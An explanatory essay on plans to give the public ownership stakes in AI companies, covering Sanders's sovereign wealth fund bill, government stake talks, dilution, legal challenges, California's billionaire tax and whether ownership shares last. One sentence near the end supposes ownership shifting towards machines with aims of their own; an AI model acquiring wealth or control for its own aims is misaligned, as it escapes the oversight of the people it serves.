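Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced his plan for the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in a speech on 1 June 2026 and introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would give the Treasury half of each large AI company through a one-time tax payable only in the company's own stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public services or for payments to citizens. The bill justifies this by declaring AI a public resource, because developers trained their models on books, code, art and conversations without permission or payment. This supports some kind of public claim, but people around the world produced the training material, and only Americans would receive the money.

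The tax would fall on any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes running large data centres, making chips and other hardware for them, building advanced robots, and developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. Nvidia and OpenAI would therefore each owe half their stock. The threshold is based on receipts rather than profits, which Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls a savvy choice, since most AI companies do not yet make a profit. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off, and only the AI part would owe the tax.

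A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the financial interests of the other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. Because the Treasury would receive half of every class of stock, it would hold half of any shares that give a founder extra votes. With half the votes, the commission could block any resolution that needs a majority, and could usually pass one, because the other shareholders would seldom all vote the same way.

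The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the value of a half stake in the covered companies at about $7 trillion, based on June 2026 valuations. A yearly payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. These direct payments would use up the whole payout, so the health care, education and housing that Sanders also promises would depend on the companies' growth.

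The source of the cash is less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because private owners would hold the other half of the stock on the same terms, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to give the fund its $350 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Dividends on that scale would compete directly with spending on new data centres.

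Sanders also says that if AI valuations collapse, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but anyone who owns half a company bears half its losses. If the fund lost 40 per cent of its value, a payment of $1,000 would shrink to about $600.

### OpenAI's offer, the White House talks and Intel

In April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill, OpenAI made a milder proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI companies*, 2026). According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested to the Trump administration in 2025 that AI companies donate shares to such a fund. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants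 all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5 per cent contribution from each leading company.

At the November valuation reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), a gift of 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, each person would get about $9. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent, his valuation implies a fund of $700 billion, which would pay each person about $100 a year at the same rate. A holder of 5 per cent cannot make a company pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anyone.

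OpenAI may have other motives for offering a stake. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions winning over the public, befriending President Trump and securing government contracts. A company that fears losing half its stock might also offer 5 per cent to reduce that risk. Anthropic has proposed something similar, and Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes the company's call for national sovereign wealth funds "with stakes in AI".

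Trump has described a government stake in AI companies as almost "a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes his proposal as voluntary, with the government taking shares directly in companies that agree. Fortune (2026) relays a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

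The administration already had a model in its deal with Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about a tenth of the company. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* puts the price at up to $8.9 billion. The money came from federal grants that Intel had won but not yet received, so its shareholders gave up the stake largely for money they already expected. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

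Intel is therefore a weak precedent for Sanders's bill, because the company consented, though under pressure, and received money, and the state gained little control. The deal does show that an American government can become a large shareholder within weeks and without a vote in Congress. By late 2026 the administration held stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported by CBS News. In US Steel it took a "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

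None of the plans for a public fund had become law by December 2026. Fortune found no cosponsors for Sanders's bill in June, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, however, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his, and Trump could veto it. After the election Sanders, in *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*, urged the new majority to pass a 5 per cent wealth tax on billionaires, which would tax individual owners rather than companies. In December, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, he was planning to bring back a different bill that would suspend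 the development of advanced AI.

Trump's talks with AI companies had produced no published terms by July. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that in late November he told the New York Post it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. He had not raised this with Nvidia, and he told CNBC that he worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

### Taking half a company without touching it

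If a company has N shares and the state is to end up with a fraction s of the total, the company must issue

new shares = N × s ÷ (1 − s)

To give the state half of its stock, a company has to issue as many new shares as already exist. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis by a free-market policy group, gives the example of a company with 100 shares that must create 100 more. Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but their percentage of the company halves. The next table shows other cases, assuming that the state pays nothing and the company's total value stays the same.

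| State's stake (per cent) | New shares for every 100 old ones | Value left in a $1,000 holding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | $980 |
| 5 | 5.3 | $950 |
| 10 | 11.1 | $900 |
| 50 | 100.0 | $500 |

Financiers call this dilution. The share of national wealth held by Britain's landowners shrank because other people's wealth grew, whereas here a law would immediately cut what owners hold, without their consent. Sanders's version would transfer both value and control without payment, so it is a seizure in economic terms, even if the courts classify it differently. OpenAI's version would be a gift from the company, though a small shareholder who objected could not block it either.

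The method avoids nearly everything that made industrial firms hard to seize. The Dutch authorities controlled Nexperia's voting shares but could not make the staff in Dongguan obey. The covered American companies have most of their managers and data centres under the government that would receive the shares, and no manager would need replacing on the first day. Staff, machines and customers would stay, so the share of a company's value that survives the transfer could be close to one. Shareholders could not withhold their money in protest, because they have already handed it over. They have always relied on courts, votes and governments' wish to attract new investment to protect them from this kind of transfer, rather than on human-held networks.

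Two details of Sanders's bill would still destroy some value. AI companies pay many of their engineers partly in stock, and an engineer with $2 million in shares would be left with $1 million. The company could issue more shares to make up the difference, but would then owe the Treasury an equal number. Some of the best-paid people would probably leave for companies below the $200 million threshold or for laboratories abroad.

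The forced separation could cost more. A company such as Google uses the same data centres and research staff for AI models and for its older products, and would have to divide them within 90 days. The bill's literal wording also forbids a company in any other business from owning part of an AI company. Amazon, which committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, would then have to sell its stake, probably at a low price if other large investors had to sell at the same time. The surviving share of value would be highest at a company that does only AI.

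### Lost investment

The bill gives investors a reason not to build more data centres, because it adds a permanent requirement to the one-time tax. Whenever a covered company issues more shares, it must give the Treasury the same number.

Suppose that a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, and the Treasury and private owners each own half. It sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre that is worth what it costs. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the Treasury still owns half, or $55 billion. The new investors would not have paid $10 billion for less than $10 billion of stock, so the earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, a loss of $5 billion. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

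A company could avoid this by borrowing the $10 billion or using its own profits, because neither requires new shares. That is easier for Nvidia than for a developer that still loses money, and heavy borrowing would make any crash worse. Investors in start-ups face a similar problem. If they think a young company will cross the threshold, they will assume they can keep only half of what they build, and will reject any project expected to return less than double their money.

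The Center Square also reports a worry that AI companies would move abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American if its former shareholders kept more than half of the stock after a move, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did substantial business there. These rules deal fairly well with a company that only changes its address, but they can do much less about an engineer who founds a new company in London or Singapore with foreign money.

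Sanders may see lower investment in AI as partly a benefit, since he says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Other advocates of public shares may not want to make this argument. It is also hard to reconcile with his hope that the fund will grow until it can pay for health care and housing, because that growth depends on the companies prospering.

Japan's land reform shows that a large seizure need not frighten other owners if it has a clear limit and creates many winners. AI shares are a harder case because their ownership is less concentrated than it looks. The Congressional Research Service counts eight companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, that make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If AI accounts for half the value of those companies and the state takes half of the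 AI portion, a saver with $100,000 in a fund that follows the index would lose about $10,000 and need ten yearly payments of $1,000 to recover it. People with no investments would gain from the start and might strongly support the transfer, but millions of ordinary pension savers would lose money, as would a few billionaires.

A smaller stake does less harm to investment. If companies expected to give up 5 per cent once, a project would need to return about 5 per cent more to be worth building. Expectations of further takings matter more than the figure, though. An investor who sees the state take 5 per cent without payment may reasonably wonder whether it will take more later.

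### The state as owner and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, he points out that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute or subsidise them. An owner with these powers can favour its own companies over their competitors. Axios notes that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help such companies grow. Officials might then hesitate to delay a dangerous product or break up a monopoly.

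The American Action Forum also warns that companies could use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. American antitrust law generally bars anyone from sitting on the boards of two competitors, but Sanders's commission would put directors with the same instructions on every board in the industry. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating rivals' behaviour, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors share the same goals.

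Sanders would answer that fewer than a dozen people control the industry now and that nobody elected them. As protections, his bill bars commissioners from holding an interest in a covered company, and from working for one for five years after they leave. The commission must publish its votes every quarter, and the fund may not rescue a failing AI company. The commission's independence from the president is less certain. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit on the president's power to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a president free to dismiss commissioners could direct half the votes in every large American AI company.

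A government could reduce these conflicts by accepting shares without votes, much as the US government agreed to stay passive at Intel. Giving up votes would prevent a government from misusing them, but it would also make the public's income less safe, because the public would have no say if managers stopped paying dividends or moved profits elsewhere.

### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a court treated the share issue as a taking, the Treasury would owe the owners roughly what the shares were worth and would gain almost nothing. If the court treated it as a tax, the Treasury would owe no compensation. The Congressional Research Service says that covered companies or their shareholders may challenge the share issue as a taking.

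Defenders of the bill can cite *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), in which the Supreme Court repeated that taxes are not takings. But *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916), which upheld the income tax, left room to strike down a measure so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. Opponents can cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court found a taking when a federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. Sanders's bill likewise demands particular property, and it does not let a company pay in cash instead.

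The tax could also be challenged under the Constitution, which requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. That would make little sense for a tax on a few companies, since residents of Mississippi would owe as much per head as those of California. Excise taxes on business activity are exempt from the rule, which probably explains why the bill calls its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity". A court might still treat it as a direct tax, because the amount due depends on how much stock exists and not on how much AI the company sells. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on undistributed foreign profits but left open whether Congress could tax wealth itself without dividing the tax among the states.

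Shareholders might not have the right to sue. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took nearly 80 per cent of the company, and a large shareholder sued over the loss. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because it belonged to AIG, not the shareholder. An AI company could sue in its own name, but waiting until the Treasury's directors joined the board would be risky because they might oppose the suit. No earlier federal tax closely resembles Sanders's, so the outcome of a challenge is hard to predict.

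DeHaven also objects to the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds grew from oil that the governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too. Congress can write that into a bill, but doing so would not give the state legal title to OpenAI's shares, so the legal case still depends on the power to tax.

### How safe the public's share would be

If one of these plans passed, citizens would depend on the new fund much as shareholders depend on their stock today, and someone could take it from them too. Trammell and Ho think the main choice in sharing the wealth from AI is how much control to give people over the capital itself. The following table lists the schemes in their order, from least control to most, and adds who could most easily cut off the income from each.

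| Scheme | What a citizen has | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The goodwill of rich owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | A cash payment set by law | The legislature |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A payment from shares the state owns | The legislature or the fund's managers |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and votes in the citizen's own name | A legislature that changes the rules of ownership |
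| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus the power to stop some machines | Anyone who can disable the switch |

A basic income leaves citizens with only the control they have as voters. A sovereign wealth fund adds a shareholder's powers, and it can collect dividends even from a company that has moved beyond the reach of the tax authorities. Universal basic capital gives every citizen income-producing assets of their own, so their claim on companies does not pass through the state. Trammell and Ho concede that this ranking by citizen control is not perfect. Citizens may have more influence over a company through a democratic fund that votes its shares as a block than as millions of small shareholders who never attend a meeting.

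Sanders's fund is in the middle of the table, and the public's claim on it would be weaker than his speeches suggest. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund each year. Congress would have to pass a separate law to pay anyone, and no citizen would own a share or have a right to a payment. Payments could also be cut, as they were in Alaska, where the governor reduced the oil fund's yearly dividend by about half in 2016. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend must compete with other spending in the annual budget. The bill lists recent Alaskan payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

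Bessent's plan to use Trump Accounts is closer to universal basic capital, since each child would own the investments. People can lose such assets by selling them too early. When Russia privatised its industry in the 1990s, it gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares, and many sold theirs for very little to people who understood what they were worth. A scheme can forbid sales, but holders would then receive an income from their assets without being able to sell them to raise money in an emergency.

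Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out shares when people could buy their own with a basic income, and they give three possible reasons. People used to living on wages may save too little. Wide ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few, as some of America's founders thought widespread gun ownership would. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than an individual and buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. This last reason is somewhat persuasive for AI, since OpenAI had still not listed its shares on a stock exchange in November 2026.

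Citizens who owned shares personally could still lose value through the method that Sanders proposes to use on current owners. A later government could order the companies to double the number of shares again and give the new ones to someone else. Citizens would keep all their shares, but each share would be worth half as much. Voters would object, and their objection would be strong protection as long as elections mattered. But people whom the economy no longer needs might also lose their political power.

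### The argument from lost leverage

Versions of this worry appear in Trammell and Ho's essay, in the blogger L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), and in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Trammell and Ho present it as a common concern that they only partly share. The argument begins with the Industrial Revolution, when factories needed workers who could read and who lived close together. Such workers could organise, and strike if employers refused their demands. Governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers, and so had reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and eventually let them vote. On this account, democracy and the welfare state owe a good deal to employers' and governments' need for ordinary people.

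Automation would make strikes much less disruptive. If every worker in a modern economy stopped for a month, the year's output might fall by perhaps 8 per cent if nearly everything stopped. If machines did 99 per cent of the work and could run alone, the same strike would reduce it by less than 0.1 per cent. Governments would also depend less on workers for revenue. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of US federal revenue, so Washington has a strong interest in people having jobs. A government that relied on taxes from data centres would care about their owners instead. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence as they became less useful, without anyone planning it. Firms and governments would replace them one decision at a time, each for sensible reasons.

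Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work has little economic value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the old. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that prevents such support from lasting. Rich people pay their taxes partly because other rich people's taxes fund courts that would punish them for cheating, and a similar arrangement might continue after human work lost its value.

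The elderly are a weak example of a group supported despite having little leverage, because they vote in large numbers, and most younger workers have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. People with lifelong disabilities are a better example, since many have never been able to threaten a strike, but they too live among relatives and neighbours who work and vote. Present welfare states show that a working majority will support a minority that does not work, but not whether the owners of machines would support nearly everyone.

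Countries that live on oil come closer to the imagined case, because their governments can collect most of their revenue without much help from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits but much less political power than voters have in Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil. So a state can keep supporting people after it stops needing their work, at least where money is plentiful. Citizens' political power looks more fragile, though it seems to help if institutions are already strong when the money arrives. Even these countries are imperfect tests, since they still need people as soldiers and officials, and the Gulf states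 rely on millions of foreign workers whom they treat far less generously.

If machines raised output per person tenfold, the owners could give everyone today's average income with a tenth of what the economy produced. Mild goodwill might be enough for that. But people would have no remedy if the goodwill ran out. Trammell and Ho say they know of nobody who proposes to rely on an agreement among rich owners to keep giving. A shock could upset such an agreement, or the owners could renegotiate it among themselves.

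Ordinary shares could be a less dramatic way to protect citizens than a kill switch, if wealthy families, foreign funds and the companies' own managers held the same shares. A government could not then dilute the citizens' holdings without also taking from people who still had power to resist. If citizens instead held a special class of stock, a government could cancel it without affecting other investors.

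## A tax on billionaires: California's Proposition 40

In November 2026 Californians voted on a tax that would have fallen on the owners of AI companies rather than the companies. Proposition 40 would have charged every resident worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5 per cent. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored it to make up for federal cuts to Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the California Secretary of State's voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, 90 per cent of the money would have gone to health care and the rest to education, food assistance and the cost of running the tax. Voters rejected it and approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets.

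### What the tax counted

Anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, would have owed the tax on what they were worth on 31 December if that was more than $1 billion. It covered shares, private businesses, art and intellectual property anywhere in the world. Exceptions included pensions, most retirement accounts and real estate that the owner held directly. The rate climbed from zero at $1 billion to 5 per cent at $1.1 billion and applied to the whole fortune, so someone worth $2 billion would have owed $100 million.

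Most founders of technology companies hold their wealth in shares, and the rules for valuing them were contentious. GrowSF's *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*, an annotated copy of the legal text, gives the details. Listed shares counted at their market price. For a private company the starting point was

taxable value = (book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit) × share owned

This formula would have put a low value on an AI developer that makes no profit. The text therefore set a minimum value at the price investors had paid in any funding round in the previous two years. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) calculate in *California Billionaires* that a round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. The tax due on a founder's stake would have more than doubled in three months.

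Founders often hold a larger share of a company's votes than of its stock, and the measure presumed that an owner's stake in a private company was at least as large as their share of the votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of a private company worth $20 billion and casts 40 per cent of the votes. The founder's stake is worth $2 billion, but the measure would have presumed it was worth $8 billion. The 5 per cent tax would then have been $400 million, a fifth of the stake's real value. The Tax Foundation, a research group critical of the measure, warned that this could undermine founders' control of their companies. The founder could have rebutted the presumption with a certified appraisal and "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumed stake was too large. Founders who owed more tax than all their publicly traded assets were worth could also have postponed part of it until they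 took money out of the business.

Much of the wealth at stake was in companies that build AI or supply it. Boll and colleagues find that technology made up 73 per cent of California billionaires' wealth at the end of 2025. By July 2026 Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang together held 41 per cent of the total, or $948 billion. Their combined fortune had more than quadrupled in the three years to the end of 2025, an increase Boll and colleagues link to the AI boom. Google and Meta still earn a great deal from advertising, so only part of the $948 billion is strictly AI wealth.

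### Why land was exempt

Land cannot be moved, so a government worried about flight would normally tax it first. Boll and colleagues explain that the sponsors exempted real estate because it is usually subject to property tax already. They also had a political reason, as the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* notes, because the exemption avoided a fight over Proposition 13, the 1978 limit on California's property taxes that many homeowners value.

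The exemption would have cost the state little. Estimates from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University imply that homes made up less than 3 per cent of the billionaires' wealth. Company-owned offices and data centres were not exempt, because their value counted as part of the company's.

The tax also depended on where the owner lived, not where the asset was. If Page moves to Florida, California can no longer tax his Alphabet shares, even though the company's headquarters stays in Silicon Valley. California could still tax a vineyard in the state wherever its owner lived. Corporate tax is more like the tax on the vineyard, because California taxes companies according to their sales in the state, and a founder's departure does not reduce it.

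### Who left, and what the tax would have raised

The union filed its proposal in October 2025, eleven weeks before the residence date. Six prominent billionaires announced that they had left in time. *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years* (Bove, 2026) names them as Page, Brin, the investor Peter Thiel, the lender Don Hankey, the former Uber chief Travis Kalanick and the film director Steven Spielberg. They were about 3 per cent of the state's billionaires, but Joshua Rauh and four colleagues at Hoover estimated that they took $536 billion with them, nearly 30 per cent of the taxable wealth. According to CBS News, the study estimated that the tax would raise $30 billion, compared with the sponsors' estimate of $100 billion.

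The departures explain only part of that gap. If $540 billion was 30 per cent of the taxable wealth, $1.26 trillion remained, and 5 per cent of that is $63 billion. Rauh and colleagues get a slightly higher figure at this stage because the six held closer to 28 per cent. They set out their first calculation in *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* and later revised its last step.

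| Step | Revenue (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the $2.19 trillion the sponsors started from | 109.5 |
| Without homes and three people who had never been liable | 94.2 |
| Without the six who announced they had left | 67.5 |
| First version: without others assumed to have left quietly | about 40 |
| Revised version: with a discount for lawsuits in place of the quiet departures | about 30 |

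The sponsors reached $100 billion by subtracting 10% from the first line to allow for avoidance. Their starting figure wrongly included Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who had left California in 2020. The second and third lines correct for particular people and assets, but the last two depend on judgement. In the first version, Rauh and colleagues inferred the quiet departures from responses to European wealth taxes. In the revised version, they used that evidence as a check, and cut the remaining revenue estimate by more than half to account for the risk that the tax would fail in court.

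Boll and colleagues doubt that most of the six had left. California applies a strict test of residence, and Brin reportedly still worked in Silicon Valley and divided his time between California and Nevada. Because the tax failed, no court will decide where he or Page lived on 1 January. The three researchers expected the tax to raise $104 billion, using share prices from July 2026 and excluding Ellison, or $89 billion if Page, Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick had all left in time. Page accounts for most of the difference. Saez, one of the three, gave the sponsors unpaid advice on the measure's design, while Hoover leans libertarian. The state's Legislative Analyst predicted only "tens of billions".

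The two groups also disagree about the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. Rauh and colleagues treated the loss as permanent and concluded that the state would end up about $25 billion worse off. With the 1.5 per cent discount rate that Boll and colleagues attribute to them,

cost of a permanent loss = yearly loss ÷ 0.015

so losing $1 billion a year for ever costs as much as losing $67 billion now. If the loss lasted only five years, it would cost about $5 billion. Boll and colleagues think that people would not stay away for ever because of a tax that came once. Rauh and colleagues reply that it might not come only once, since Proposition 40 would have removed a limit on such taxes from the state constitution. They point to a "temporary" tax on high incomes that California introduced in 2012 and later extended. In the same election that rejected Proposition 40, voters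 made that tax permanent, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports. The billionaires' suspicion was therefore reasonable.

A state collects less when billionaires move away, but a wealth tax may still raise substantial revenue. Studies of regional wealth taxes in Spain and Switzerland suggest that each percentage point of permanent yearly tax drives away about a tenth of the taxable wealth. Boll and colleagues calculate that, if California's billionaires responded the same way, a 1 per cent yearly tax on them would raise 88 per cent of what it would raise if nobody moved. However, those studies followed millionaires, and their average response is a poor guide to what California's billionaires would do. Four people own two-fifths of the billionaires' wealth, so one person's decision to move can cost the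 state billions.

### The case for the tax

Supporters argued that California's income tax barely reaches its richest residents. The state taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them, and founders seldom need to sell. Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Alphabet wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023. Economists including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz wrote in an open letter that from 2019 to 2025 billionaires paid California income tax equal to only 1.6 per cent of their $1.4 trillion gain in wealth.

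That comparison is a little unfair, because ordinary homeowners do not pay income tax on rising house prices either. Boll and colleagues make a better one by counting a shareholder's part of company profits as income even if the company pays no dividend. On that measure, the four richest Californians paid 1.3 per cent of their income in California income tax, compared with an average of 4.4 per cent for all residents.

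The economists also observed that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared. Its share of the money invested in American start-ups rose from 60 per cent in 2025 to 82 per cent in the first half of 2026. But a few AI companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of the increase, so it is weak evidence of how the tax would have affected anyone else. The number of billionaires in the state also rose slightly in early 2026. Huang, the richest of those who did not object, said he was content to pay the tax.

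### Money and the vote

Proposition 40 was losing by 52.8 per cent to 47.2 per cent when the Associated Press called the result, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. Wealthy opponents had given $378.4 million to defeat it, while the campaign in favour had raised $33.5 million. Brin alone gave $102 million. KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* puts his fortune at $231 billion, so the tax could have cost him more than $11 billion, over 100 times his donation. Even on the lowest revenue estimate, the opponents together spent little more than a cent for each dollar of tax they might have had to pay.

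The spending could have decided the result, since the margin was less than six points, but nobody can test that. The same donors paid for Proposition 41, another measure designed to block the tax, and nearly 55 per cent of voters rejected it. The state Democratic Party supported Proposition 40, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, and the main teachers' union opposed it. John Matsusaka, an economist quoted by CalMatters, says that campaign money does not change people's core values but can exploit their uncertainty, and that voters listen to the other side when their own is divided. A poll just before the election found only 46 per cent in favour of the tax.

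Proposition 42 passed more narrowly, with 51.3 per cent in the count reported by CBS News. It bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests, intellectual property and other personal property, and most taxes that apply retroactively. It does not cover real estate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026), so California's constitution now protects shares in an AI company from a new tax of this kind, but not the land under a data centre. Legislators cannot repeal the ban, so if the union tries again in 2028, as it says it may, it would also have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42.

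### Protection without workers

Both defences that the billionaires used would work just as well if machines ran every company in California and nobody needed human work. An owner could still move to Florida, or anywhere else that would accept them, and could still pay for advertisements as long as they had money and elections could be influenced by it.

The opponents' message did depend on the economy, however, so automation could push the vote either way. Opponents told voters that billionaires would leave and take tax revenue and jobs with them. If machines replaced most workers, the warning about jobs would lose its force, and people without wages would have more reason to vote for the tax. But the warning about revenue might become stronger as the state came to depend on taxing capital.

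The billionaires also had allies with much less money. Supporters of Proposition 42 presented it as a defence of ordinary people's retirement savings, and firefighters campaigned for it. That appeal works when millions of voters own some shares. If a small group held nearly all the wealth in AI, it could still buy advertisements but would have fewer people to speak in them. People with small holdings could not pay for a campaign like Brin's and would have to rely on their numbers.

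### A tax that is harder to leave

A federal tax would be much harder to avoid by moving. American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, so billionaires would have to give up their citizenship to escape it. The United States already charges rich people who do so income tax of up to 23.8 per cent on all their unrealised gains. Boll and colleagues estimate that such gains make up at least 80 per cent of California billionaires' wealth, so leaving would cost a typical one about 19 per cent of their fortune. That is far more than a single tax of 5 per cent, but if the tax were charged every year, leaving would be cheaper after a little more than four years. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed wealth tax deals with this by adding a 40 per cent exit tax on people worth more than $50 million, according to Dayen (2026).

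Earlier in 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, joined Senator Sanders in introducing a 5 per cent federal wealth tax. The Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California’s ultra-rich would harm the economy* predicts a constitutional challenge if the federal tax passes. Owners could also spend heavily to influence Congress, wherever they live.

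## Do ownership shares last when capital compounds?

Owners who escape every tax and keep all their shares can still end up with a small part of a growing economy, as Britain's landowners did. Writers on AI disagree about whether this would happen to the people who own the machines when automation begins. Some think early owners could keep their share almost indefinitely, while Beren Millidge expects it to shrink with every round of investment until it is close to nothing.

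### Why fortunes fade while people do the work

The case for lasting shares starts from a model that plainly does not fit the past. Next year's resources come from this year's, and whoever owns the resources owns what they produce. An owner with wealth W, who earns a return r and reinvests a fraction s of it, then has

next year's wealth = W × (1 + r × s)

If all owners earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction, nobody's share changes. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's wealth today would still have 1 per cent in three centuries. If some owners reinvest a larger fraction than others, those owners gradually acquire nearly all the wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year. One group reinvests all its returns, while the other spends half of its returns. The first group holds about 91 per cent of the combined wealth after fifty years and 99 per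 cent after a hundred.

Nothing like this has happened. If it had, the most patient investors would by now dominate the world economy and save nearly all their income. On this view, it hasn't happened because people are the most valuable resource and nobody can own the next generation. A mill owner in 1800 could leave his son the mill, but not the engineers born in 1850, who would sell their skills to the highest bidder or start their own firms.

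If AI systems cheaply replaced workers and managers, most value would lie in machines, land and ideas. Whoever built a machine could own both it and whatever it built. Ownership shares might then stabilize soon after machines replaced human work, and last for a very long time. This argument is speculative, and ownership could still shift greatly during the transition, perhaps towards machines with aims of their own.

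Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument. Once AI does the work of entrepreneurs, nobody can get rich by founding a business. If everyone also has an equally good AI adviser, all fortunes grow at the same rate, and each family keeps the wealth rank it had when human work lost its value.

### How leakage shrinks a share

Leakage is the part of new wealth that goes to new owners instead of existing ones. Millidge argues that existing owners can keep their share of a growing economy only if they capture all the new wealth, and that they cannot do this because they do not know what their assets are worth to other people.

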